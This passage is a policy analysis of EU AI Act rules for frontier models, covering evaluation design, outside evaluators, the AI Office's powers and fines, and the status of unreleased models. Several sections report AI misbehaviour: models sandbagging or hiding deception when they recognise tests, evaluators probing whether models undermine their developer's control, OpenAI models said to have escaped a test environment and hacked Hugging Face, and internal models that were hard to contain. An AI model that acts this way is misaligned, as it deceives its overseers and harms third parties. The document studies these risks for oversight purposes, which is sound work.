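Most of the evidence in a Model Report comes from model evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Article 55(1)(a), as given in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, requires "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" and documented adversarial testing, but does not name a test or protocol. Most of the detail comes from the Code's Safety and Security chapter.

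### What counts as a good test

Signatories can test a model in many ways, such as giving it exam questions or practical tasks, or having experts attack its safeguards. They can also run a human uplift study, which compares volunteers who attempt a task with the model's help to others who attempt it without. Signatories must also do some open-ended testing, because fixed questions only test for dangers that somebody has already thought of.

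Whichever method they use, the test must have internal validity, meaning the result is accurate for the test itself. A high score on exam questions is not good evidence of the model's ability if it saw the answers in training. The test also needs external validity, meaning the result is a reasonable guide to what happens outside the test. A model that breaks into a practice network with no security staff might fail against a real company.

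Results must also be reproducible, meaning that another team using the same data, code and settings would get consistent results. A provider can show this by sending its test materials securely to the AI Office. Publishing them is riskier. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Canadian institute favours openness but would withhold material such as datasets on biological weapons, because publication could help attackers and let test questions leak into training data.

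The chapter also requires testers to put effort into elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do, for example with better prompts, more computing time, extra tools or fine-tuning. Without that effort, a low score may only reflect weak testing. Signatories must at least match the elicitation that relevant attackers could manage. If a criminal group would connect the model to hacking software, the testers have to do the same. They must also test the model with the tools it will have in real products.

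### One evaluation in numbers

Suppose a provider wants to know whether its model could help criminals break into company networks. It builds 100 tasks, each a practice system with a flaw to find and exploit. The model gets a command line, a code editor and a fixed amount of computing time per attempt. A program counts an attempt as successful if the model retrieves a hidden file. Professional hackers try the same tasks once each and solve 60, which is the human baseline. The provider has set a threshold of 50 solved tasks, above which the model needs stronger safeguards.

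The provider still has to decide how many attempts the model gets at each task. Suppose the model succeeds 80% of the time on each of 20 easy tasks, 20% of the time on each of 30 medium tasks, and 2% of the time on each of 50 hard ones. If *p* is the chance of success in one attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

**1 − (1 − p)ᵏ**

With five attempts, the chance for a medium task is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The expected results for the whole set are:

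| Attempts per task | Easy (of 20) | Medium (of 30) | Hard (of 50) | Total solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 6 | 1 | 23 |
| 5 | 20 | 20 | 5 | 45 |
| 10 | 20 | 27 | 9 | 56 |
| 50 | 20 | 30 | 32 | 82 |

The same model is below the threshold with five attempts and above it with ten. With 50 attempts it also beats the professionals, though that comparison is unfair because they had only one. A score therefore means little unless the provider reports the number of attempts. Some providers do report it. Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) mentions "pass@5" results, which count a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds.

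There is a good case for allowing many attempts in cyber tests and fewer in biological ones. A hacker usually learns within seconds whether an exploit worked and can try again until an alarm goes off, but someone growing a pathogen might need weeks to discover that the model's advice was wrong.

A score near a threshold can also fall on the wrong side by chance. If the 100 tasks are a random sample of the flaws the provider cares about, a score of 45 has a standard error of about five points. The true success rate could plausibly be from 35% to 55%, so the provider can't be confident that the model is below the threshold. Using 400 tasks would halve the standard error.

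### How much testing is enough?

At 50 attempts per task, the provider has to run 5,000 attempts. In February 2026, eleven researchers from the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, published a paper in *Science* on how to decide whether such effort is justified. They apply proportionality, the principle of EU law that a burden should not exceed what its purpose warrants. Knowledge4Policy's *New paper in Science* (2026) describes their three steps:

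- **Suitability:** does the test reveal enough about a specific risk?
- **Necessity:** would a less intrusive or less costly test reveal about as much?
- **Balancing:** is the information worth the burden?

The first step would rule out a virology quiz that every recent model passes, because the quiz no longer distinguishes dangerous models from harmless ones. If two tests are equally informative but only one requires access to the model's weights, the second step favours the one that doesn't.

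The hacking example shows how the third step might work. Going from one attempt per task to ten adds 900 runs and reveals 33 more tasks that the model can solve, while going from ten to 50 adds 4,000 runs and reveals only 26 more. If each run costs €20, the first increase costs €18,000 and the second €80,000. Both seem reasonable for a company that spends tens of millions of euros on training, if the result decides which safeguards a dangerous model gets. An uplift study that occupies hundreds of volunteers for months would be less clearly reasonable.

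Nobody knows exactly how informative a test will be before running it. The researchers ask evaluation developers to document how effective and burdensome their tests are, so that others can compare them. Until such records exist, a company could use proportionality as an excuse to choose the cheapest test. AISI reports that the French institute recommends starting with light tests and going deeper if they show a signal. That saves money, but it is only safe if the light tests draw out the model's capabilities reasonably well, because otherwise they may show no signal.

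The paper gives its authors' personal views and does not bind the Commission. But nine of the eleven authors work at the AI Office, so providers have good reason to read it.

### When a signatory needs an outside evaluator

Article 55 does not mention outside evaluators, so companies that have not signed the Code may be able to do without them. Signatories must, with two exceptions, have qualified independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to running their own internal tests.

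The first exception is for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. It applies separately to each risk, so a new model might need no outside test for biological weapons but still need one for hacking. If the older model later loses its status as a safe reference, the company has six months to find another reference or complete the steps it skipped. The chapter does not automatically require the company to withdraw the newer model during those months.

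The second exception applies if the company can't find a qualified evaluator. The company must have started looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and it must treat the missing outside test as added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The chapter doesn't specify how much weight to give this uncertainty. A company could make its search fail by offering too little money or an impossible schedule, so the AI Office would need to look at the terms it offered as well as the number of applicants.

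Companies must justify either exception in the Model Report, so the AI Office may not discover a weak excuse until the model is on the market.

### Who qualifies, and can a government institute do it?

An evaluator needs expertise in the risk, experience in testing models and good information security, and must agree to protect trade secrets. Its finances, operations and management must be independent of the company, and the company must not control its conclusions. The chapter does not forbid the company from paying the evaluator a fee.

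This definition does not exclude public bodies, so one like the UK AI Security Institute could probably qualify. The first draft of the Code named the AI Office as a possible tester, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. The final text names no specific tester, and the Office instead has its own powers to test models or appoint experts.

In practice, a company can't rely on an institute alone, because it can't order the institute to test a model before a planned launch or to cover all four compulsory risks. The institute may also keep its findings secret for national security reasons. Signatories must include available outside reports in the Model Report, but only as far as confidentiality allows, so the AI Office might learn that a test took place but little about the result.

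### Access, time and the right to publish

The chapter entitles outside evaluators to "adequate" access, information, time and resources. It describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. Evaluators may also need to see the model's activations and its chain of thought (the text it writes while working towards an answer).

Access to the version with the fewest safeguards is especially important. If a filter blocks a question about pathogens, the evaluator learns that the filter works but not what answer an attacker could get by bypassing it.

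However, the chapter requires such access only "as appropriate". *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) criticises the lack of a definition and proposes a taxonomy of access. It reports that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time, which makes their results less reliable. A shared scale would help readers of an evaluation see whether a reassuring result came from a thorough examination or from a few days of sending prompts.

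Companies may not store or analyse evaluators' test runs without permission. Otherwise, a company could keep the questions and train its next model on them.

After release, signatories must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer. They must publish their criteria for selecting evaluators and may not retaliate against those who follow the rules. They may normally delay publication of a finding by at most 30 business days, which gives them time to fix many flaws but prevents them from withholding an embarrassing result indefinitely.

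### METR's staff inside Anthropic

Companies' own agreements with evaluators go further than the Code in some ways and less far in others. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The six METR staff have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes (*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require redactions.

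The first results appeared on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. This is relevant to the EU rules because the Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help competitors move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and to say which findings depended on the redacted material.

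METR also used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

The earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) had stricter terms. It drew only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could veto or redact it, but did neither. Deeper access later gave METR much better evidence, but more of that evidence was too sensitive to publish. The public can therefore check less of METR's reasoning and has to trust its judgement more than before.

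### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September to give outside evaluators employee-level access too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found this pilot much more restrictive than the pledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but also finds that the agreements fall short of what Altman promised.

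Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public terms. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December checking how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. It will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to their raw chains of thought. OpenAI approves the participating staff, decides on requests for further access, and pays for computing but not for Transluce's work.

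Transluce controls its own report, but OpenAI can ask it to redact non-public information. Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models, though a board committee of the OpenAI Foundation will receive the complete findings. Transluce can tell the public which access requests OpenAI declined and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. It says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

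Apollo's team is larger and will stay longer. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will look for signs that models try to undermine OpenAI's control during training, testing and use by staff. Apollo, too, may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

Neither company's arrangement would by itself satisfy the Code. The work of METR, Transluce and Apollo helps in judging loss of control, but the AI Office can't use it to judge whether a new model could help someone make a nerve agent. For that, a provider needs specialists such as SecureBio, which also evaluates models for Anthropic. The Code also requires outside testing of the particular model, so a review of how the company tests its models can't take its place.

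### How independent are the evaluators?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

The Code's definition focuses on money, operations and management. It calls for suitable conflict-of-interest policies but does not specify whether a friendship or a shared office disqualifies anyone. A strict ban on such ties would exclude many of the few people who can test frontier models well, because they know the people who build them. METR's openness about its ties and its published disagreement with Anthropic are some evidence of its independence, but not enough to establish it.

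Gyges's other objection, that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, seems stronger, and it seems to apply to the whole arrangement, because a company chooses its evaluators, sets the terms and can decline to renew them. Transluce takes no fee, but it hopes for a fuller assessment of OpenAI in early 2027, and harsh findings might put that access at risk. An evaluator whose main work requires one company's permission could arguably be "operationally" dependent on it, which the Code forbids. The AI Office could reduce the problem by publishing guidance on such cases or by asking evaluators to report directly to it. The Code already lets evaluators send the Office details of the access and resources they received.

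### When a model recognises the test

A model may behave differently if it detects a test. The Code treats underperforming to evade oversight as a form of deception, and requires signatories to minimise the risk.

How much this weakens a result depends on what the test measures. If a model recognises a hacking exercise and still solves 56 tasks, it clearly can solve them. A low score is weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability, because the model could have failed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Fine-tuning the model on correct solutions can sometimes bring out a hidden ability.

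Tests of what a model tends to do are more vulnerable. Suppose a model deceives its users in 4% of ordinary tasks but never when it recognises a test. An evaluator will measure a rate of 2% if the model recognises half of the tests, and 0.2% if it recognises 95% of them. Running more tests won't correct this underestimate, because it only makes the measurement of the wrong rate more precise.

Evaluators can make tests more like real work, or search the model's chain of thought for signs that it suspects a test. Neither method is foolproof, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives this problem as one of three reasons not to rely on tests of the finished model. The others are that serious harm can occur inside the company before release, and that safety also depends on the company's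 procedures. Evaluators who can examine records of real internal use have evidence that doesn't come from a staged test.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that anyone can yet audit this kind of risk properly. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and training may simply have taught models to do well on the benchmarks. Companies also rarely make structured safety claims that an outsider could confirm or refute. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building evaluations around such claims.

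The justification in a Model Report partly addresses this, but requiring state-of-the-art tests can't make up for weaknesses in the best tests available. For loss of control, a provider whose tests find no problem should still keep a wide safety margin and have safeguards that would work if the results were wrong.

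## What the AI Office can demand, test, order and fine

A provider tests its own model, chooses its outside evaluators and writes the report that justifies a release, but the AI Office can check all of this. Under Article 88 of the Act, only the Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models, and it does so through the Office (Orrick, 2024). The next articles let the Commission request information, test models and give orders. Article 94 gives providers procedural rights, and Article 101 sets the fines.

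The Commission does not have to use these powers in order of severity. It can fine a provider for failing to publish a training summary, for example, without testing the model.

### What can set off an inquiry

The Office can look into a provider on its own initiative. Article 89, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, lets it take the actions it needs to monitor compliance, including whether providers follow approved codes of practice.

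The same article gives downstream providers a right to complain. If the Lyon firm asks the Californian company what types of data its model learned from and gets no answer, the firm can fill in a complaint form in any official EU language. It can explain there why it counts as a downstream provider, describe the facts and attach evidence. According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), officials treat complaints confidentially but do not accept anonymous ones.

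This may deter the firms that depend most on a provider. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) warned that a provider could retaliate with worse access, higher prices or cancellation, and asked the Commission to keep complainants' identities confidential by default. The final rules on evaluations and fines, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), protect confidential information in general but do not mention complainants' identities. They do give complainants the right to comment before the Commission closes any proceedings it opened because of their complaint.

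The Porto newspaper, which suspects that a provider ignored its opt-out, has no comparable right because it does not build anything on the model. The European Commission's general complaints tool covers AI systems and excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55. The newspaper can still write to the Office, but it would not have the status of a complainant. People who work with a provider can report violations anonymously through a separate whistleblower tool.

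The scientific panel can also prompt an inquiry by sending the Office a "qualified alert". Under Article 90 of the Act, it can do this if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must describe the facts and give the panel's reasons. The Commission can then use its powers to investigate, after informing the European AI Board, which represents the member states. According to the European Commission, the panel has 60 members, most of them academics, who serve renewable 24-month terms, and no more than three may be nationals of the same country. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel.

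An alert needs a majority of the members, so 31 of the 60 must agree (Springlex, *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, 2025). This prevents alerts based on one expert's hunch, but collecting 31 votes could take time when a dangerous model is already in use. However, the panel can meet at short notice. On 9 October 2026 it held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models, on how well people can monitor models, and on AI that improves itself.

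### Requests for information

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission may request the documents that providers must keep under Articles 53 and 55, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. A request must give its legal basis, purpose and deadline, specify the information required, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider's lawyers may reply for it, but the provider remains responsible for their answers. The scientific panel can ask the Commission to make a request on its behalf.

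Suppose the Californian company sets its threshold for stronger safeguards at 50% and reports that its model completes 42% of a simulated cyberattack. Officials could ask how many attempts the model had, which tools it could use and what happened in each run. They might learn that the company gave the model one attempt, when a criminal would make ten.

The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that their title, "Simple request for information", undersold them. He describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative and reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

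Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, explained the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models about four subjects:

- how they protect models and physical infrastructure, including against theft by people or by an AI;
- how much access they give outside evaluators;
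- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with the copyright rules, compared with the 21 that had fully signed the Code of Practice by September. Virkkunen said it had contacted developers that had not published the training summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Some of them may not have been late, because providers of models from before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Still, it seems that informal contact had not been enough to get basic information from much of the industry.

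Virkkunen did not name the recipients. She said the Commission had left some providers out because it had already been in close dialogue with them. An outsider therefore can't judge a provider's conduct by whether it received a request.

Euractiv reports that if a company doesn't answer a request, the Commission can send a second one and then fine the company. Article 101 does not require a second request, so sending one seems to be a procedural choice.

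### When the Commission tests a model itself

Written answers are weak evidence because the provider writes them. The European Commission's *Article 92* therefore lets the Office evaluate a model itself, but only in two cases. It can check whether any provider complies with the Act if the information it requested is insufficient, and it can investigate the systemic risks of a model in the higher tier, particularly after an alert from the panel. It must consult the AI Board in both cases.

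The Act mentions access through APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A provider could have spent months arguing about what else that covers. The implementing regulation, in force since August 2026, prevents much of this argument by listing other forms of access. Each is useful for a different kind of test:

| Access | What an evaluator could do with it |
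|---|---|
| API | send the model prompts, as a customer would |
| Model weights | retrain the model to find out what it can do once it stops refusing |
| System state, to inspect and change | look for internal signs that the model recognises a test |
| Source code | check how filters and monitoring work |
| Hosting infrastructure | check how well the provider protects the weights |
| Internal access, up to an employee's level or beyond | examine internal tools and versions that customers never see |

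METR has employee-like access at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it, whereas the Commission can demand such access and fine a provider that refuses. But its demand must suit the purpose of the evaluation. Officials would struggle to justify asking for a model's weights just to check whether a training summary names the right websites.

The Commission's decision must specify the components, the technical means and the deadline. It may also set a minimum speed and capacity, which can determine whether a test is feasible. The hacking evaluation, for example, has 100 tasks with 50 attempts at each. If an attempt takes ten minutes, running all 5,000 one after another takes almost 35 days, while running 50 at a time takes about 17 hours.

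Uuk also wanted an explicit right to test the model without its safeguards. The final regulation does not mention a version without safeguards, but it forbids technical constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". A filter that blocks every question about pathogens would probably count as one. Uuk had also asked for the length of an evaluation to reflect the model's complexity and risk, but the regulation leaves the length to the Commission.

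Under the regulation, the Commission can require the provider to switch off logging of officials' use of the model, but only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. As with outside evaluators, the logs could reveal the test questions. They could also let the company adjust the model during the test. But logs also help a company detect intruders and show later that officials used a faulty setup. Officials would be wise to keep full records of their own, because a provider that faces a fine will want to examine how they got their results.

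### Choosing independent experts

The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations. It normally finds them through a public call and can keep a standing list, but it may appoint members of the scientific panel directly. It can also hire experts through public procurement. The rules do not settle whether a national institute could serve as an independent expert.

When the Commission assesses an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any evaluations the expert has done for it. It must also consider contracts with any model provider over at least the previous 12 months. Experts declare their interests, keep what they learn confidential and maintain proper security. The provider can object to an expert, and the Commission can end the appointment if the expert's independence comes into serious doubt.

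These rules are looser than those for medicines and food. Uuk points out that the European Medicines Agency restricts experts who worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years, while the European Food Safety Authority asks experts to declare their interests from the past five years. He complained that the draft did not require a declaration of interests. The final version does, but the Commission need only take past ties "into account", and the rules do not stop an expert from joining the provider soon after the evaluation.

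A stricter rule would be difficult, as the scientific panel's membership shows. One member, Marius Hobbhahn, is a founder of Apollo Research, which has a team working inside OpenAI. The Commission could appoint him without a public call, but would have to consider Apollo's contract with OpenAI even if the model came from Google. If it excluded everyone with such ties, it would lose many of the people who know how to test frontier models. Uuk accepts this problem and would ban current ties from the start but let experts come straight from industry until August 2028, with stricter limits on past ties afterwards. This seems a sensible compromise.

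### Orders to fix, restrict or withdraw a model

The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission "request" measures from a provider. The word is misleadingly mild, because the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply. It can ask the provider to:

- comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright, the training summary and the EU representative;
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level;
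- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

The first item omits Article 55, which contains the extra duties for the most capable models. Suppose the Californian company does too little adversarial testing. The Commission can order it to correct its documentation, but the list includes no equally simple order to do more testing. The Commission can order safeguards only after it has evaluated the model and found serious cause for concern. It could instead fine the company for breaching Article 55. It could also restrict the model, although a court might find that disproportionate if nobody had shown the model to be dangerous.

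A negotiated solution may therefore be more likely. If a provider offers during a structured dialogue to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. For instance, the provider might promise to limit a hacking feature to vetted security firms. If it broke that promise, the Commission could reopen the case.

Withdrawal stops a model from being supplied further, while a recall aims to take it out of use. A company that runs a model on its own servers can do both by switching off access. If it has published the weights, it can remove its download page, but it can't retrieve the copies people already have. The Commission's strongest order is much less effective against an open model, so officials need to spot a serious danger before release.

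In urgent cases the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. It can do this only if there is a risk of serious damage, for instance to health or safety, and evidence that at first sight points to a breach of the Act. But under the Code of Practice, the Office may receive the Model Report as late as release day, so it could rarely stop a launch in time unless earlier contact with the company had given it reason to worry.

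The Commission can take interim measures only before it opens formal proceedings for a fine. Uuk called this limit arbitrary, since an investigation may uncover the worst danger halfway through, but the final regulation kept it. The limit probably does little harm, because the Commission can still use Article 93 to have a model withdrawn after proceedings open.

### Working out a fine

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules for general-purpose models. It can also fine one that fails to answer a request, gives misleading information, refuses access for an evaluation or ignores a measure under Article 93. The maximum is:

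**the higher of €15 million and 3% of worldwide annual turnover**

At a turnover of €500 million, 3% equals €15 million, so the percentage sets the limit for any larger company. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. For a start-up with a turnover of €40 million, 3% is only €1.2 million, so the maximum is €15 million, more than a third of its turnover. The Commission must keep the fine proportionate, so it could hardly impose that sum on the start-up for a late document. It has to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, as well as any commitments the company made to it or under a code of practice.

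For a large company, losing the European market could cost more than the fine. If the €20 billion company earned a quarter of its turnover in the EU, a €600 million fine would equal about six weeks of its European sales, so a longer withdrawal would cost it more in lost revenue.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The reply may not exceed 50 pages, though supporting evidence can go into annexes. The provider can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline. It can also see the documents behind the findings, with confidential parts removed. Normally, only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom it names in advance may read the unredacted file.

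The minimum period of 21 days is short for a dispute about test results. An independent team would need about four weeks to repeat the Commission's test if it took the 20 business days suggested in the Code. The Commission should allow more time in such cases, unless the danger is urgent, in which case it has other powers.

A provider can challenge the fine before the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts the five years, but the total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time in court. The regulation sets no other deadline for the Commission to finish an investigation.

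The Act may also lack a way to keep pressure on a provider that refuses to cooperate. Both Article 101 and the implementing regulation mention "periodic penalty payments", which grow for as long as a company disobeys, but neither explains when the Commission can impose them on model providers or how high they can be. Uuk raised this objection to the draft, and the final version did not fix the problem. A rich company might therefore prefer a single fine to opening its servers, although refusing a further request could bring another fine.

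### Stronger powers over the products

The AI Office also supervises many products built on general-purpose models. The Digital Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), expanded this role. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 75*, the Office alone supervises an AI system if the system's developer, or another company in its group, also developed the underlying model. It also supervises systems that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines.

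The Office therefore supervises the Californian company's chatbot, while a national authority still supervises the Lyon firm's claims tool. Even when a company uses its own model, national authorities still supervise systems connected with products such as medical devices, and systems for critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. They also supervise certain systems supplied by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions.

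A national authority that suspects a system the Office supervises breaches the Act can ask the Office to investigate, and the Office must say within four months whether it will. If the Lyon firm turned its tool into hiring software and the national authority could not get the information it needed about the underlying model, the Office would have to supply, within 30 days, the information it considers relevant.

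The amendment gave the Office new powers over these systems, including on-site inspections and binding commitments, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains. Those powers have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

The amendment also provides for daily penalties, which the rules for models leave unclear. Under *Article 75c*, the Office can impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover to make a company answer questions, admit inspectors or obey a decision. For the company with €20 billion in annual turnover, the limit is about €2.7 million a day, and penalties at that rate would pass €600 million after a little over seven months.

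The Office has an express power to inspect a company's premises over its chatbot, but Articles 91 to 93 contain no such power for the model inside it, even though the Act locates systemic risk in the model. The right to demand access to a provider's infrastructure partly makes up for this, as does employee-level access. It would still be simpler to give the Office the same inspection powers and daily penalties for both the chatbot and the model.

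The procedure for these new powers is also unfinished. On 19 November 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, was still commenting on a draft in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*. The institute broadly supported the draft but wanted better protection for outsiders who give the Commission information.

### Is the Office too slow?

The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in late July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Agence Europe reports 40 people working on AI safety, possibly because it counts a slightly wider group. Alessandro Abate, the Office's lead scientific adviser, is also on the scientific panel.

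If ten developers each released three advanced models a year, the unit would receive 30 full Model Reports, nearly one for each member of staff. Each report covers at least four risks and the company's security. The same staff would also have to prepare evaluations and defend their findings against well-funded companies. Outside experts can do some of the testing, but officials still have to choose and supervise them and decide what the results mean in law.

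Critics want the Office to use its powers more actively. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, called for this after OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, Gao reports. The Commission says it is already doing so. Virkkunen said in Dublin in October that the Office had started enforcing the rules and that "we stand ready to take all necessary steps", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). By then the Office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that summer. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this a first test.

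The Office sent dozens of formal requests within a month of getting the power to do so, in the middle of the European summer holidays, so it is unfair to call its first weeks slow. Four months is also not long for a case of this kind, because the Office needs a careful record. A fine that the Court of Justice cancelled would encourage other companies to resist.

The criticism is stronger on testing. No compulsory evaluation, order or fine under these articles appears to have become public by early December 2026. Asking companies about security and outside evaluators adds to the many company documents the Office already had. An evaluation that starts a year after launch may examine a model that few people still use. The Office can investigate a frontier model's systemic risks without first suspecting a breach. It could start by testing one model for one risk, such as cyber offence, and comparing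 its result with the provider's.

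## Unreleased models and serious incidents

The AI Office has powers over a model only if the Act covers it. Most duties begin when a company places a model on the EU market, but the safety failures that drew the most attention in 2026 happened while OpenAI and Anthropic were running their own tests. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to such tests, and the Commission's first major case may depend on the answer.

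### When the duties begin

The definition of a general-purpose AI model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market". Article 2(8) of the Act separately excludes research, testing and development work on a model before its release. A company becomes a model's provider only when it places the model on the market. Under these provisions alone, a model that only the company's own staff can use is outside the Act.

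Other provisions apply much earlier. A company that estimates, before the large training run, that a model's training will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the European Commission within two weeks, which can be long before release. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks from a model's development as well as from its release and use. In its guidelines, the Commission counts a model's lifecycle from the start of the large pre-training run and expects providers to assess and reduce systemic risk continuously from then on. Signatories of the Code must have a Framework and run quick tests while the model is in training. The Code's glossary defines "use" of a model to include use by the company itself.

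However, the most informative steps are tied to the model's release. A signatory must complete the full risk assessment before releasing a model, and normally sends the Model Report by release day. If it never releases the model, neither deadline arrives. The AI Office would know from the notification that the model exists and roughly how much compute went into it, but might never see a test result.

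The Code can't settle whether the Act covers such a model. Its safety chapter applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, so it relies on the same disputed definition.

### Three ways to read the Act

The narrowest reading is that the risk duties begin at release. This reading follows the wording of the exclusions most closely. It also fits the Act's character as a law about products, since a Californian laboratory that sells nothing in Europe would not expect the EU to regulate its experiments. But it does not fit well with the duty to assess risks arising from development. A company could assess those risks when it releases the model, but that would be too late to stop a model that escaped during training.

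Under a lifecycle reading, the risk duties apply from pre-training onwards to any model that the company means to place on the EU market. This reading matches the guidelines and explains why companies must notify the Commission so early. Its weakness is that whether the duties apply depends on the company's plans, which can change. For example, the duties would cover a test in March if the company planned to release the model in June, but not if it meant to keep the model for itself.

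The third possibility, that internal use can count as placing a model on the market, comes from recital 97. The recital lifts the duties when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The European Commission infers the converse in its answers to common questions, where it counts a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential for a product or service, or that affect the rights of people in the EU.

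Suppose only the Californian company's staff can use its strongest model. Under the internal-use reading, the Act doesn't cover the model if a few researchers are studying why it sometimes lies. But if the company uses it to rank applicants for jobs in Dublin, the Act applies because the model affects people's rights.

The Act does not define "essential", and the term is harder to apply if the model writes most of the code for the company's public chatbot. The company could argue that the model is merely convenient, because it managed without such a model two years ago. But if it has since cut its programming staff and could not maintain the chatbot without the model, the model seems essential.

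The Commission supports the reading that internal use can trigger the duties, but a court might reject it. The Act defines making a model available as supplying it for distribution or use on the EU market, and a company that uses its own model doesn't supply it to anyone. Recital 97 describes when the duties don't apply, which is weaker support than an article stating when they do.

The question has become more pressing because companies now have models much stronger than the ones they sell. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI both have such models, that these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the Act's duties begin only at release, a company that judged a model too dangerous to sell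 would have fewer duties under it than a competitor that sold a weaker one.

Keeping a model in-house prevents customers from misusing it, but employees still can, and the model can still be stolen or escape. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

### What counts as a serious incident

Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

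- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
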